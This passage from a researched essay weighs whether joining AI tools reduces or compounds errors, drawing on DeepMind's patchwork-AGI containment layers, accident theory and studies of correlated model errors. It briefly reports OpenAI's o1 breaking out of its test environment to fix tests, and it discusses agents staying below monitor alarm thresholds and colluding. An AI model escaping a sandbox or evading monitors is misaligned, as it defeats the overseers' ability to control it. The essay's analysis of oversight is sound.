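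The claim that agents bring agentic risk has weaker support. A coding agent asked to repair a fault plans the work, edits the code, runs tests and stops. It chooses its own steps, but its goal ends with the repair. Drexler, in *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, therefore interprets today's "agentic" products as ways to organise work on particular tasks.

However, giving a system a limited goal does not limit the means it uses. *Aren't AIs just tools?* reports that OpenAI's o1 model, given a bounded task, broke out of its test environment to fix broken tests. It apparently did so to finish the task, so the case is stronger evidence of unexpected methods than of a lasting ambition.

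The popularity of these agents is also weak evidence that they replace narrow tools. People used to do much of the work these agents do, and the agents run on general models, so they may have succeeded more because they can do many tasks than because they act on their own. Mistakes are also easier to fix in software than in medicine, where the harm from delayed treatment can be permanent. Tests expose many software errors quickly, and an engineer can usually restore an earlier version.

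For the argument to hold in an emergency department, an agent would have to save more than its errors cost, including lawsuits, the hospital would have to give it a standing goal, such as short waiting times, and a coordinator made of bounded parts would have to do clearly worse than the agent. Coding agents are evidence on the first condition, but only for software. The second depends on what managers ask for, and they could turn a request about one patient into a standing goal with a single sentence. Gwern himself says that regulation, the fear of rare disasters and the risk of correlated failures might slow or stop agents, though he expects the pressure towards agents to continue.

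### General ability from limited parts

The argument from combination doesn't require any tool to lose its market. Its fullest version is in *Distributional AGI Safety*, a Google DeepMind paper by Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025). They define AGI as a system that can perform any task people routinely perform, and propose that it may first appear as a "patchwork" of agents that have complementary skills but each fall short of AGI.

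Their example is a financial report. Agent A, the coordinator, has agent B search for market news and company filings. Agent C, which specialises in reading documents, extracts figures such as revenue and net income. Agent D, which can run code, analyses the trends. Agent A then combines the results into a summary. Together they can produce a financial analysis that none of them could produce alone.

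A car factory can also do things that none of its parts can do alone, so an ability that exists only in the group does not by itself make the group an agent. To get from group ability to agency, Tomašev and colleagues draw an analogy to companies. Some philosophers hold that a corporation can have beliefs and motives distinct from those of its members, and a network of AI agents might come to have them too. Alternatively, the agents might behave like traders, each following its own incentives while prices coordinate them.

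Tomašev and colleagues expect networks of AI agents to grow for economic reasons. A frontier model costs too much for most tasks, so businesses pick cheaper models that are good enough and then need a way to send each task to the right one. Shared protocols are just as important. The Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic introduced in 2024, connects AI systems to sources of data, and Google's Agent2Agent protocol lets agents communicate with one another. Tomašev and colleagues think such standards may increase general capability as much as improvements in the individual agents do. The network will stay sparse if connecting agents remains expensive, but if it costs almost nothing, the network could become complex faster than anyone can build safeguards for it.

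The change could also be sudden. If a network already has all the necessary skills but its coordinator often picks the wrong agent, a better coordinator could make the whole network more capable without any other part changing. A person or an automated process might install it. The network might not even need a coordinator if agents can find each other and buy the skills they lack.

People can also be part of the patchwork. Tomašev and colleagues would still count a network as AGI, in a weaker sense, if it set the objectives and gave people only narrow or physical jobs. An emergency department could come to fit this description without anyone installing an agent, if a doctor stopped questioning the list's order and examined whichever patient it put first.

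### Recognising and containing a patchwork

A single powerful model can be tested for general intelligence, but a patchwork of agents may reach it without a clear moment when it does. Tomašev and colleagues would look for a network that routinely solves problems none of its members can solve alone, over a wide enough range of mental tasks. Monitors could track the hardest tasks that the best groups complete and how often new partnerships produce new abilities. They could also map which agents exchange information and watch for stable, busy clusters, which the paper calls "intelligence cores".

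The paper proposes four layers of defence:

| Layer | Purpose | Example | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market design | Sets the rules under which agents deal with one another | A closed marketplace with guarded exits and automatic halts | Agents are useful only if they can affect the outside world, and each exit is a possible leak |
| Baseline agent safety | Sets minimum standards for each agent | A switch that also stops any work the agent has passed on | Strict containment of one agent may be impossible |
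| Monitoring and oversight | Looks for new kinds of failure while agents work | A search for intelligence cores | Agents may learn to stay just below a known alarm threshold |
| Regulation | Supplies authority from outside | Liability rules and compulsory insurance | Whoever captures the central infrastructure could disable the safeguards |

One of the market rules bears directly on double counting. An agent would pay a fee to add text to a shared database, and the fee would rise with the text's similarity to verified entries already there, so text that was 95% redundant would be expensive to add. The junior doctor's "probable infection", which only repeated the image reader's result, might have incurred a high fee. But so might the opinion of a second doctor who had studied the X-ray independently and agreed, because similar wording doesn't prove a common origin. Tomašev and colleagues accept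 that redundancy is sometimes desirable and that the fee would need a separate estimate of value for each kind of problem.

They also acknowledge that safety checks take time and computing power, so careful agents may lose business to careless ones unless buyers will pay more for certified safety. They expect the four layers to be robust only if the layers mostly fail for unrelated reasons. Using the same foundation model for the agents, their monitors and the judges of their contracts would make the layers more likely to fail together.

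Like Drexler, Tomašev and colleagues hope that people will find it easier to regulate visible dealings among many systems than the hidden reasoning of one. But they consider it an advantage that the members of an AI group may be copies of one model, since this reduces conflict within the group, whereas Drexler thinks such similarity makes collusion easier.

### What the patchwork would need

In a 2018 talk that Effective Altruism published, Drexler said that the C in CAIS, for "comprehensive", plays the same role as the G in AGI. The patchwork hypothesis therefore contradicts him less than it appears to. The disagreement is over whether a combined system with general ability also has aims that no person gave it.

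The ability requires a sufficient range of skills and a coordinator that chooses well among them. The network also has to keep errors from piling up as work passes from one agent to the next, and testing whether it can requires experiments on groups of models. Tomašev and colleagues offer a hypothesis and an illustration but report no experiment of their own. The aims require something that keeps the network working towards one result after individual tasks end. A coordinator with a standing goal and a lasting memory could do this. Competition could also do it if the combinations that survive are those that bring in money, which is close to what Drexler called a tropism. In the financial report example, however, the work ends when A delivers the summary.

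Progress in single models also weakens one reason to expect a patchwork. Tomašev and colleagues noted that most models could not complete software tasks that take a person more than about three hours, but the best models now often complete tasks that take a person a day. A general model with a search engine and a way to run code can write the financial report by itself. B, C and D are then just tools that A uses, and anyone who wants to know the system's goal needs to examine only A.

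## Whether joining tools removes errors or creates them: the engineers' dispute

A joined system can rank the wrong patient first even if no part of it is an agent. Engineers who build such systems generally expect joining to reduce mistakes, because each source makes up for what the others miss. Researchers who study accidents answer that the connections between parts cause mistakes of their own. Their argument developed from the study of nuclear power stations and chemical plants, decades before language models existed.

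### What joining can fix

Sources of information fail under different conditions. Radar works through cloud, which blocks a camera, but it gives much less detail. If two detectors each miss 20% of the vehicles in an area, and their misses are unrelated, together they miss 4%. As with votes, the gain is smaller if the detectors tend to miss the same vehicles. Using both also raises more false alarms. If each wrongly reports a vehicle in 5% of empty places, at least one of them does so in nearly 10%.

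Joining also exposes contradictions. The image reader's 67% for bed 12 looks unremarkable by itself, and so does the laboratory's 14%. Only someone who has both can see that they conflict. Some errors can be caught only by comparison with an outside source. In *The Ineliminable Anchor*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove that if two situations leave the same record, no number of monitors reading only that record can tell them apart. Their example is a bibliography entry, which looks the same whether or not the cited paper exists. They also mention a Deloitte report, published by the Australian government, that contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. The invention came to light only after a university researcher alerted the media.

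The same applies in the emergency department. If someone files an X-ray of the patient in bed 13 under bed 12, a tool that reads only the image cannot detect the error, but a program that also has the blood results, the notes and an older X-ray might.

Without such a program, doctors and analysts have to join the sources themselves. They open one system after another, copy out some numbers and remember the rest. Supporters of Maven point to large savings in time and staff, but accuracy matters too, because copying by hand causes errors such as the double counting for bed 12. A fair test of joining software would therefore compare it with the busy person who does the job now.

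### Normal accidents

Charles Perrow, an American sociologist, made the best-known case against this optimism after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania. His book *Normal Accidents* (1984) describes two properties that together make a system prone to accidents nobody can foresee. A system has complex interactions if its parts can affect one another in ways its designers did not plan and its operators cannot quickly understand. It is tightly coupled if its processes run in a fixed order with little slack, so that trouble spreads before anyone can stop it.

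*Accidents, Normal*, an encyclopedia article on the theory, gives examples of systems that are tightly coupled or have complex interactions, but not both. A dam is tightly coupled, and its failure may be a disaster, but people can understand what went wrong. A university has complex interactions but is loosely coupled, because another teacher can take over a class. A nuclear power station has both tight coupling and complex interactions.

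Four things failed at Three Mile Island. Three of them had failed before, and the fourth was a newly installed safety device. The operators could easily have handled any one failure, but the combination produced instrument readings that were correct but misleading. The operators followed their training, which made matters worse, and over half of the reactor core melted. The rest might have melted too without the insight of someone who arrived about two hours into the accident. Perrow called such accidents normal because they are an inescapable part of the system, even if very rare.

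Hospitals may fit the description. AHRQ, the US federal agency for health-care research and quality, considers many health-care organisations complex in Perrow's sense, but only hospitals tightly coupled as well. A decision picture adds complexity, because the doctor sees a list instead of the X-ray and because several tools may depend on one foundation model. Whether it also tightens the coupling depends on the design. A doctor who can ignore the list and walk round the beds has some slack, but there is much less if the system automatically orders scans and assigns beds from the list.

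Perrow also identified an organisational dilemma in systems that are both tightly coupled and complex. Tight coupling calls for central decisions, because only the people at the top can see the whole system and there is no time for discussion. But when interactions are complex, decisions should be local, because the people closest to the trouble can make sense of it. Decision pictures favour central decisions, even though local staff may know things the list does not contain, such as a nurse who notices that the patient in bed 12 is sitting up and eating breakfast.

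The theory applies to fewer accidents than its name suggests. According to *Accidents, Normal*, accidents caused by ordinary component failures are far more common than system accidents, and preventable. Even Bhopal, Chernobyl and the Challenger disaster do not count as true system accidents, because people made large, avoidable mistakes. So joined tools could make fewer everyday errors than separate ones and still produce an occasional failure that no separate tool would have caused. The practitioners and Perrow could then both be right, and whether to join the tools would depend on how bad the rare failures are.

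### The reply from aircraft carriers and air traffic control

Other researchers asked why some dangerous operations have so few accidents. They studied two aircraft carriers, US air traffic control, electricity grid management and firefighting teams, and called them high-reliability organisations. They found that leaders and staff agreed on the importance of safety, learned from near misses and simulations, and kept backups for people and equipment. These organisations also seemed to avoid the dilemma about who decides. The navy, for example, has a strict chain of command, but even the lowest-ranking sailor on a carrier may call off a landing.

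This suggests that good organisation can make joined systems safe. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, object that the high-reliability researchers studied the wrong systems. Air traffic control is safe largely because its designers loosened the coupling by dividing the sky into sectors, limiting what passes between them and keeping aircraft far enough apart for controllers to correct mistakes. The researchers also described people working with "nearly full knowledge of the technical aspects of operations". Nobody has such knowledge of a large neural network, let alone of several that exchange results.

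Dulac and colleagues also note that safety rarely conflicts with other goals on a carrier in peacetime, when the navy can postpone flights in bad weather. Emergency departments do not have that option with their patients. Health care also has a weaker safety record than the organisations in those studies. *Safety III*, a paper applying Leveson's ideas to medicine, describes progress in reducing preventable harm since 1999 as relatively limited outside a few areas.

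The carrier's rule about landings may still be worth copying. It lets junior people stop a landing but not order one. A hospital could likewise let any nurse move a patient up the urgency list but require a senior doctor's agreement to move one down.

### Accidents without a broken part

Perrow's examples start with something failing, but Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued that accidents can also happen when every component works as specified. *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004) describes a computer-controlled chemical reactor in England. The program was supposed to respond to any fault by sounding an alarm and leaving all the controls as they were. One day the computer received a signal that a gearbox was low on oil, when catalyst had just entered the reactor and the computer had only begun to increase the flow of cooling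 water. It sounded the alarm and kept the flow low. The reactor overheated and discharged its contents into the atmosphere.

The emergency department could have the same flaw. Suppose the ranker is set to keep a tool's last result whenever that tool stops responding, which is sensible for a short interruption. If the laboratory scoring tool goes offline for an update just as a patient gets worse, the ranker will keep using a reassuring score from two hours earlier, even though every program has followed its specification.

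A mismatch between two sources of information can have the same effect. The pilots of an American Airlines jet approaching Cali, Colombia, in 1995 wanted to fly to a radio beacon called Rozo. Their chart labelled it R, but in the aircraft's navigation computer R meant a beacon called Romeo, near Bogotá. A pilot typed R, and the aircraft turned towards the mountains and crashed. Leveson lists seven explanations for the mistake, from haste in the cockpit to the lack of an international standard for navigation databases. Better charts and computers would not have helped unless they used the same labels.

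Adding a second version of a component may not help either. NASA flew an experimental aircraft with two versions of its control software to protect against programming errors. Every software problem in the flight tests came from the program that managed the two versions, which was much more complex than the control software itself. A hospital that adds more image readers and a program to count their votes takes a similar risk.

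Leveson concludes that reliability and safety are different properties. An engineer can test whether a valve meets its specification, but cannot call it safe without knowing the plant around it. Safety is therefore a problem of control, in which designers decide which combinations of conditions must never occur and make sure something prevents each one. For the urgency list, one such rule might be that an old blood result never affects a patient's position unless the list shows how old the result is.

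This makes Leveson less pessimistic than Perrow. Dulac and colleagues argue that Perrow was right that backups add complexity, but that he considered no other way to improve safety. Engineers can also remove hazards, simplify designs or loosen connections. They can limit damage without foreseeing its cause, just as a ship carries lifeboats even though nobody can list every way it might sink. On this view, a hospital may join its tools, provided it analyses the connections between them as carefully as the tools themselves.

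### How learned models become entangled

Machine learning makes that analysis harder. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015) describes what Google engineers had learned from maintaining prediction systems. "Technical debt" is a programmers' term for the extra work that a quick solution creates later. The paper predates today's language models, but four of the problems it lists do not depend on the type of model.

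They summed up one problem as "changing anything changes everything". A model learns how much weight to give each input in combination with the others, so a change in one input can make the other weights wrong. Suppose the image reader has a 60% threshold for reporting "infection" and tends to overestimate the probability. The hospital installs a more accurate version, which gives 55% for X-rays like the one from bed 12 and so reports "infection" less often. The laboratory risk score learned from records in which the absence of that word meant the lungs were almost certainly clear. It therefore gives these patients too low a risk, and the urgency list gets worse even though the image reader has improved.

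Corrections can also pile up. Suppose the laboratory score underrates the risk for patients over 75. Retraining it would take months, so the hospital adds a small program that moves these patients up the list. This puts some nursing-home residents too high, so a second program moves them back down. When the vendor finally repairs the laboratory score, the two corrections remain and now put older patients in the wrong place. The hospital may refuse the better score, because accepting it would mean redoing everything built on the old one.

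People can also start using a tool's output without its makers knowing. The hospital's bed manager might write a spreadsheet that reads the urgency list every hour and reserves a ward bed for anyone who scores above 80. If the ranker's maintainers later changed the scale so that few patients scored that high, the spreadsheet would reserve few beds. The maintainers' tests would not reveal the problem, because the list would still be in the right order.

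Hidden feedback is harder to notice because part of the loop lies outside the software. Suppose 10% of patients who arrive with a cough have a serious infection, as do 10% of those who arrive confused. The list ranks coughs higher, so doctors test 80% of the coughing patients but only 40% of the confused ones. If the tests are accurate, the records show infections in 8% of the coughing patients and 4% of the confused ones. Tools trained on those records will rate a cough as twice as dangerous, and the list will then rank coughs higher still. The hospital could break this loop by testing a random sample of patients.

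Sculley and colleagues wrote from experience and did not measure how often these problems cause errors. Their examples also support joining tools carefully, because a hospital would avoid several of these problems by testing the whole list after each upgrade and controlling who can read its outputs.

### The arithmetic of a chain

Suppose a pipeline has four steps, each of which gives the right output for 95% of patients when its input is correct. If any error spoils the result and nothing later repairs it, the whole chain is right for

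> 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.81

or about 81% of patients. The word "independent" usually accompanies this calculation, but Li and colleagues point out that it needs no such assumption if 95% is each step's reliability given that all the earlier steps were right. If 95% is instead each step's overall reliability, the result depends on whether the errors overlap. It could be as low as 80%, if no two steps ever fail on the same patient, or as high as 95%, if all four always fail together. Shared errors, which make a vote less useful, therefore do less damage in a chain.

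Checks can recover much of the loss, provided that they rarely spoil a correct output:

| Arrangement | Right results per 1,000 patients |
|---|---|
| No checks | 815 |
| A check after each step corrects half of that step's errors | 904 |
| One check at the end corrects half of the wrong results | 907 |
| A check after each step corrects half of the errors but spoils 2% of correct outputs | 835 |

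Checking after every step lowers each step's error rate from 5% to 2.5%, which cuts the number of wrong results almost in half. But correct outputs are nineteen times as common as wrong ones, so even a low rate of false corrections adds many errors. If the checks make more than about 2.6% of correct outputs wrong, the pipeline produces more wrong results than it would without checks.

A single check at the end looks slightly better than four checks along the way, but it is probably harder to find half of the errors in a finished list than in one tool's output. A final check also comes too late if the system has already acted, for example by sending a patient home. Li and colleagues offer a formula for spacing checks. If each step is 95% reliable, thirteen steps in a row have at least an even chance of all being right, but a designer who wants a 90% chance can allow only two steps between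 checks.

### 150 failures in working systems

Arithmetic cannot show which errors occur in practice. Paul and Nandy, who described the retrieval fault that went unnoticed for eleven days, collected 150 incidents and sorted them into 23 kinds of failure. They took 97 from public reports on twelve open-source projects and 53 from companies. Each incident involved at least two interacting AI components, had a documented cause, and either affected users or alerted the engineer on duty.

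In 51% of the incidents, the system kept passing its health checks while producing wrong output. These silent failures took an average of 4.2 days to detect, compared with twelve minutes for a crash. In 34%, one component's failure grew as it passed through the others. Some of these cases showed tight coupling. In eight of ten incidents where a tool responded slowly, that tool alone cut the whole system's output by 60–80% within minutes. The most common single cause, with about 16 incidents, was a search index that no longer matched the rest of the system after an update. Sculley and colleagues had warned of a similar problem.

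These figures support the accident researchers' account of how joined systems fail, but do not show how often they fail. Paul and Nandy deliberately left out single tools and did not count the systems that ran without trouble. *Accidents, Normal* makes the same criticism of accident investigations, in which nobody examines the plants that had the same conditions but no accident. The share of silent failures could also be higher than 51%, since the collection contains only failures that somebody eventually noticed.

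Paul and Nandy then built a system with six components and deliberately introduced 23 faults, one for each kind of failure. They ran each fault a hundred times with and without each of several defences. One defence was a circuit breaker, which cuts off a component that keeps failing and sends a standard reply in its place. It reduced the average spread of a fault from 3.8 components to 0.4. Checks on output quality between components caught 73% of silent failures, and strict rules for data formats removed 92% of failures at the boundaries between programs. With three or more defences, the average recovery time fell from 28.7 minutes to 8.4.

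This supports the practitioners, because it suggests that engineers can contain many failures of joining by ordinary means. But the test favoured the defences. Paul and Nandy chose the faults from the list of failures that the defences were meant to address, and they compared the recovery times with those of systems that had only basic monitoring. They also introduced one fault at a time, whereas Perrow's theory is about several small failures that combine. They state that opportunities for failure grow faster than the number of components. This is plausible, since four tools can form six pairs and eight can form 28, but they tested a system of only one size.

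### Does the first step decide the result?

If errors pass silently down a chain, the first step should matter most. Barrak (2025) tested this in *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*, using 673 multiple-choice questions on logic, programming and school examinations. A "planner" proposed an answer, an "executor" saw that answer and solved the problem, and a "critic" reviewed the result. Barrak filled these roles with different combinations of GPT-4o, a Claude Sonnet model and Gemini 2.5 Pro (all since overtaken by newer models) and recorded whether the answer was right after each step.

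Barrak concluded that planner errors were the strongest predictor of failure. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, repeats this finding and adds that later steps corrected only a small fraction of the earlier errors.

Barrak's results are more encouraging than that. The repair rates of about 1% to 10% appear to be shares of all questions, including those the previous step had answered correctly. When GPT-4o went first on the examination questions, its answer was wrong about 40% of the time. With Claude second and Gemini third, the final answer was wrong only 9% of the time, so the later steps corrected roughly three in four of the errors. That chain also did slightly better than all three chains that began with Claude, although Claude was a much better planner than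 GPT-4o. In every role, the models repaired more answers than they spoiled.

The finding about the first step also depends on the method. The planner gave an answer instead of a plan, and Barrak attributed an error to the planner whenever its wrong answer was never corrected. With real plans, an early error could do more damage, because later steps might never receive the information they need to correct it.

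However, the later steps may have helped mainly because a stronger model answered the question again. Gemini alone answered 92.4% of the examination questions correctly, while the chain that ended with Gemini answered 90.9% correctly. A chain of three Geminis answered five more of the 673 questions correctly than one Gemini did. According to Barrak, the structured chains cost two to three times as much as a single model.

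Barrak also compared simple chains with chains that passed results in a fixed format and checked them. On the programming questions, the structured format raised the score of a chain of three Claudes from 61% to 98%. Reid and colleagues count such structured handoffs among the most effective protections against errors that spread. But Claude's first answers in the structured chains were about 96% right before any handoff, compared with 54% when it worked alone. Most of the gain must therefore have come from something other than the handoffs, perhaps clearer instructions or a better way of reading the answers.

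A better reason for fixed formats is that a missing fact leaves an empty field, and the next tool can stop and request it. If the image reader's result for bed 12 had included a required field for the time of the X-ray, the summariser could not have dropped the time without leaving a gap. But a format can't show whether its contents are true, and Reid and colleagues also recommend checking the final output against the original task. For the urgency list, a doctor could examine a random sample of patients without seeing the list, then compare the findings with it.

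### A test that would settle more of it

The most useful evidence would be error rates on the same cases before and after the tools are joined. A hospital could take a few thousand past patients whose final diagnoses it knows and show one group of doctors the separate outputs of the four tools and another group the urgency list. Researchers would then compare both groups' decisions with the final diagnoses.

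They would need to count the errors that joining removed separately from the errors it created. Suppose doctors make 100 mistakes per 1,000 patients with separate tools and 80 with the list. Joining may have removed 25 mistakes and created 5, or removed 70 and created 50. The total is the same, but in the second case 50 patients are worse off, and the new mistakes may be of a kind that nobody is used to looking for. Barrak's records of repaired and spoiled answers come closest to such a count, but they cover examination questions, not patients.

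The comparison would reveal little about Perrow's rare accidents. A failure that affects one patient in 100,000 has only about a 1% chance of appearing in a study of 1,000 patients. Engineers could look for such failures by introducing faults in pairs. The 23 faults in Paul and Nandy's experiment make 253 pairs, and testing each pair a hundred times would take 25,300 runs, which is feasible for software on a test system. The hospital would have to repeat both tests after any major upgrade, because a new version of one tool can change the whole list.

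## Whether the tools make the same mistakes

Combined tools can correct one another only if they fail on different cases, and Drexler's argument against collusion depends partly on the same condition. Researchers have tested this condition since the 1980s, first on programs that people wrote and more recently on AI models. They have mostly found that the failures overlap, although extra tools have often still been worth having.

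### What agreement is worth

Suppose five tools answer the same yes-or-no question. Each is right for 90% of patients, and their errors are unrelated. The majority is wrong only if at least three tools are wrong about the same patient, which has a probability of

> 10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.009

or 0.9%. Now suppose that in 5% of cases something misleads all five tools at once, such as a blurred X-ray. Each tool is still 90% accurate overall, so it must be wrong in only about 5.3% of the other cases. The majority is almost never wrong in those, but it is always wrong in the blurred ones, and its error rate rises to about 5.1%. A hospital that tested each tool separately would notice no difference, because every tool would still score 90%.

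The shared weakness reduces the reliability of unanimous verdicts most. Five tools that all agree are wrong about once in 59,000 times if their errors are unrelated, but about once in 15 in the blurred X-ray example. A four-to-one vote in that example is much safer, wrong about once in 5,800 times, because a single dissenter shows that nothing misled all five. Real shared causes may mislead only some of the tools. Still, a doctor who checks only when the tools disagree skips the cases where they may all share an error.

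For tools that give numbers, the effective number of sources measures the same loss. It equals *n* / [1 + (*n* − 1)*r*] for *n* sources with correlation *r*. Ten sources at *r* = 0.5 are equivalent to about 1.8 independent ones, and adding more can never raise that figure above 1/*r*, or two. Lowering the correlation to 0.25 would make the same ten equivalent to about 3.1. Once a system has a few sources, its designers therefore gain more by reducing the correlation between them than by adding more of the same kind.

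### Copied reports and a cautious rule

The note for bed 12 clearly just repeated the image reader's result, but often nobody knows whether a report is a copy. Suppose 10% of patients have an infection, and each report is positive for 90% of infected patients and 10% of uninfected ones. After two positive reports, the probability of infection is 90% if the reports are independent and 50% if the second copies the first. If there is an even chance of copying, the probability is 63%, so a moderate suspicion of copying removes most of the second report's value.

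Records of origin would show which reports are copies, but large networks cannot always keep such records. *A Quarter Century of Covariance Intersection* (Forsling, Noack and Hendeby, 2024) gives the example of self-driving cars that exchange estimates of where other cars and pedestrians are. Each car processes what it receives and passes on the result, and soon nobody can trace which sensor contributed what.

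Covariance intersection is a fusion rule for this situation. Each estimate consists of a value *x* and a variance *P*. The ordinary rule for independent estimates adds their precisions, 1/*P*₁ + 1/*P*₂. Covariance intersection gives them weights that add up to one:

> 1/*P* = *w*/*P*₁ + (1 − *w*)/*P*₂
>
> *x* = *P* × [*w* × *x*₁/*P*₁ + (1 − *w*) × *x*₂/*P*₂]

The program chooses the weight *w*, between 0 and 1, that makes the combined uncertainty smallest. If an estimate covers several quantities, such as a position in two dimensions, *P* is a matrix and 1/*P* means its inverse. As long as neither tool's stated uncertainty is smaller than the real one, the rule guarantees that the combined uncertainty won't be too small either, whatever the correlation. *Minimum Covariance Bounds for the Fusion under Unknown Correlations*, by Reinhardt, Noack and colleagues, proves that no rule of this kind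 gives a tighter guarantee for two estimates whose correlation is completely unknown. For three or more estimates, a better rule may exist.

The guarantee reduces precision. Suppose a camera locates a truck with a typical error of 1 metre from side to side and 3 metres in distance, while a radar has a typical error of 3 metres from side to side and 1 metre in distance. If their errors are independent, ordinary fusion gives an error of 0.95 metres in each direction. Covariance intersection gives 1.34 metres, which is still useful because each sensor makes up for the other's weakness. But if both sensors measure one quantity equally well, the rule gives no improvement over a single sensor, even though combining two independent measurements would halve the variance. If one sensor is better in every respect, the rule gives the other no weight.

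A similar rule for yes-or-no reports raises each likelihood ratio to a power, with the powers adding up to one. For the two reports above, 9^½ × 9^½ = 9, so the combined probability is 50% whether or not the second report is a copy. That is correct if it is a copy but 40 percentage points too low if it is independent. Allowing for correlation also doesn't help when both tools are confidently wrong, because the calculation starts from the confidence they report.

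### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

Aircraft and railway engineers faced the problem of shared errors long before hospitals did. In N-version programming, several people or teams separately write versions of the same program, and a computer runs them all and uses the majority answer. Supporters expected very high reliability because they assumed that programs written separately would fail independently. John Knight and Nancy Leveson doubted this because people working on a hard problem tend to make mistakes in the same places, even if they never meet.

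In 1986, Knight and Leveson published *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. In their experiment, 27 students at two American universities each wrote a program for the same simplified anti-missile system. The program had to decide from radar reflections whether an object was a threat and whether to launch an interceptor. The students were not allowed to discuss the work. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, because using the same set for all of them might have filtered out the faults they had in common. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million simulated cases and compared the results with those of a carefully checked reference program.

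Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right in more than 99.9% of cases. But at least two programs failed together in 1,255 cases, compared with about 127 expected if failures were independent, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). In two cases, eight programs failed at once. Chance could not plausibly explain so many joint failures, so Knight and Leveson rejected the assumption that the programs failed independently.

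About half of the 45 faults found in the students' programs involved two or more programs. Four students compared the cosines of angles when they should have compared the angles. The two comparisons are equivalent in mathematics, but not on a computer that rounds its numbers. Students at different universities still made some of the same mistakes, and even the program by the most experienced real-time programmer shared several faults with others.

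The experiment started a bitter dispute. Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of the method, and some of his former students argued that a more disciplined way of writing the programs would have removed most of the faults. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that their programs had failed less often than the critics' own programs in the experiments for which the critics had published failure rates. A NASA study of 20 programs, which used a method close to the one the critics recommended, had also found that failures were not independent. Knight and Leveson added that two programs can fail on the same input because of seemingly unrelated faults in different parts of the code. Programs may therefore fail together because the input is difficult, even if they don't contain the same mistake.

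Their reply also contains good evidence for voting:

| Experiment | Average failure rate of one program | Average failure rate of three programs voting | Reduction | Reduction if failures were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight and Leveson | 0.0007 | 0.00004 | About 17-fold | More than 400-fold |
| NASA | 0.006 | 0.0002 | 30-fold | At least 55-fold |

Voting helped a great deal in both experiments, but in at least the first, an engineer who assumed independence would have promised far more than voting delivered. Knight and Leveson objected to people relying on the promised figures for systems in which a failure could kill. They had never claimed that the method was useless.

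### The same experiment with coding agents

AI has made it easy to write many versions of a program. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with 69 combinations of agent software, language model and programming language. The 48 programs that passed the initial tests were then run on a million cases. At least two programs failed in 429 of these cases, compared with the 115 expected if the programs failed independently.

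Using different programming languages and vendors did not prevent shared mistakes. The researchers could compare the failures of 146 pairs of programs written in different languages, and 81 pairs failed on exactly the same inputs. The usual cause was a mistake in geometry. The specification asked whether three points would fit inside a circle of a given size, and many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which is sometimes larger than the smallest circle that contains them. A smaller group of failures came from an ambiguity in the specification about how to measure angles.

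Voting in threes lowered the average number of failures from 387 to 131, which Ron and colleagues regard as strong evidence for the method. But the results were all or nothing. Of the 17,296 possible trios, 11,844 never failed. Voting did not help the other 5,452, which failed about 416 times on average and never more than 419, presumably because at least two of their three members had the same fault. Much of the improvement in the average came from outvoting one very poor program, which failed 10,469 times. Without it, the average for single programs would have been about 173.

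The value of voting therefore depended on which three programs a user picked. Choosing programs from three different vendors would not have guaranteed a good trio, but testing the programs together would have shown which trios to avoid.

### Language models choose the same wrong answers

The coding agents wrote programs for one specification, but studies of language models that answer questions directly are much broader. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models chose the same wrong option on questions they both answered wrongly. Excluding the questions that either model got right prevents good models from looking alike merely because both are usually right.

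In one collection of 71 models and about 14,000 questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Random choice among the wrong options would have produced a match a third of the time. In a second collection, of 349 models and about 12,000 questions with more options, the figures were 42% and 13%. Random choice is a low baseline, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others and would attract people too. Part of the excess agreement therefore comes from the questions, but tempting questions make a vote just as unreliable as shared training does.

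Kim and colleagues also examined which pairs of models agreed most on errors. In the larger collection, sharing a company added about 7 percentage points to a pair's agreement, and sharing an architecture added about 8. In the smaller collection, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed on errors about 13 points more often than two average models, while sharing a company added only 2. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of the questions both had missed, although neither company had publicly stated a connection. A buyer therefore cannot tell from brand names how different two models are.

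Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached a similar conclusion with a different measure:

> similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two models that are each right 90% of the time would both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions by chance. If this happens on 91% of questions, their similarity is 0.5, because 91% is halfway between 82% and 100%. The researchers' full measure also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and accounts for each model's confidence. They sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model with those in its band from other developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Harder questions explained little of this, and the researchers do not know the cause.

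A model that checks a similar model will tend to approve the errors they share. Goel and colleagues had nine models grade other models' answers without an answer key, and all nine gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, even after allowing for accuracy. One grader from the Qwen family marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct but only 67% of a larger Llama model's, although the Llama model had scored higher on multiple-choice versions of the questions, 51% to 41%.

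### What shared errors cost a vote

Newer models have overtaken those in both studies, but the pattern persists. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. Models did not group by company. Claude Opus 4.5, for instance, resembled Gemini more than it resembled Claude Sonnet.

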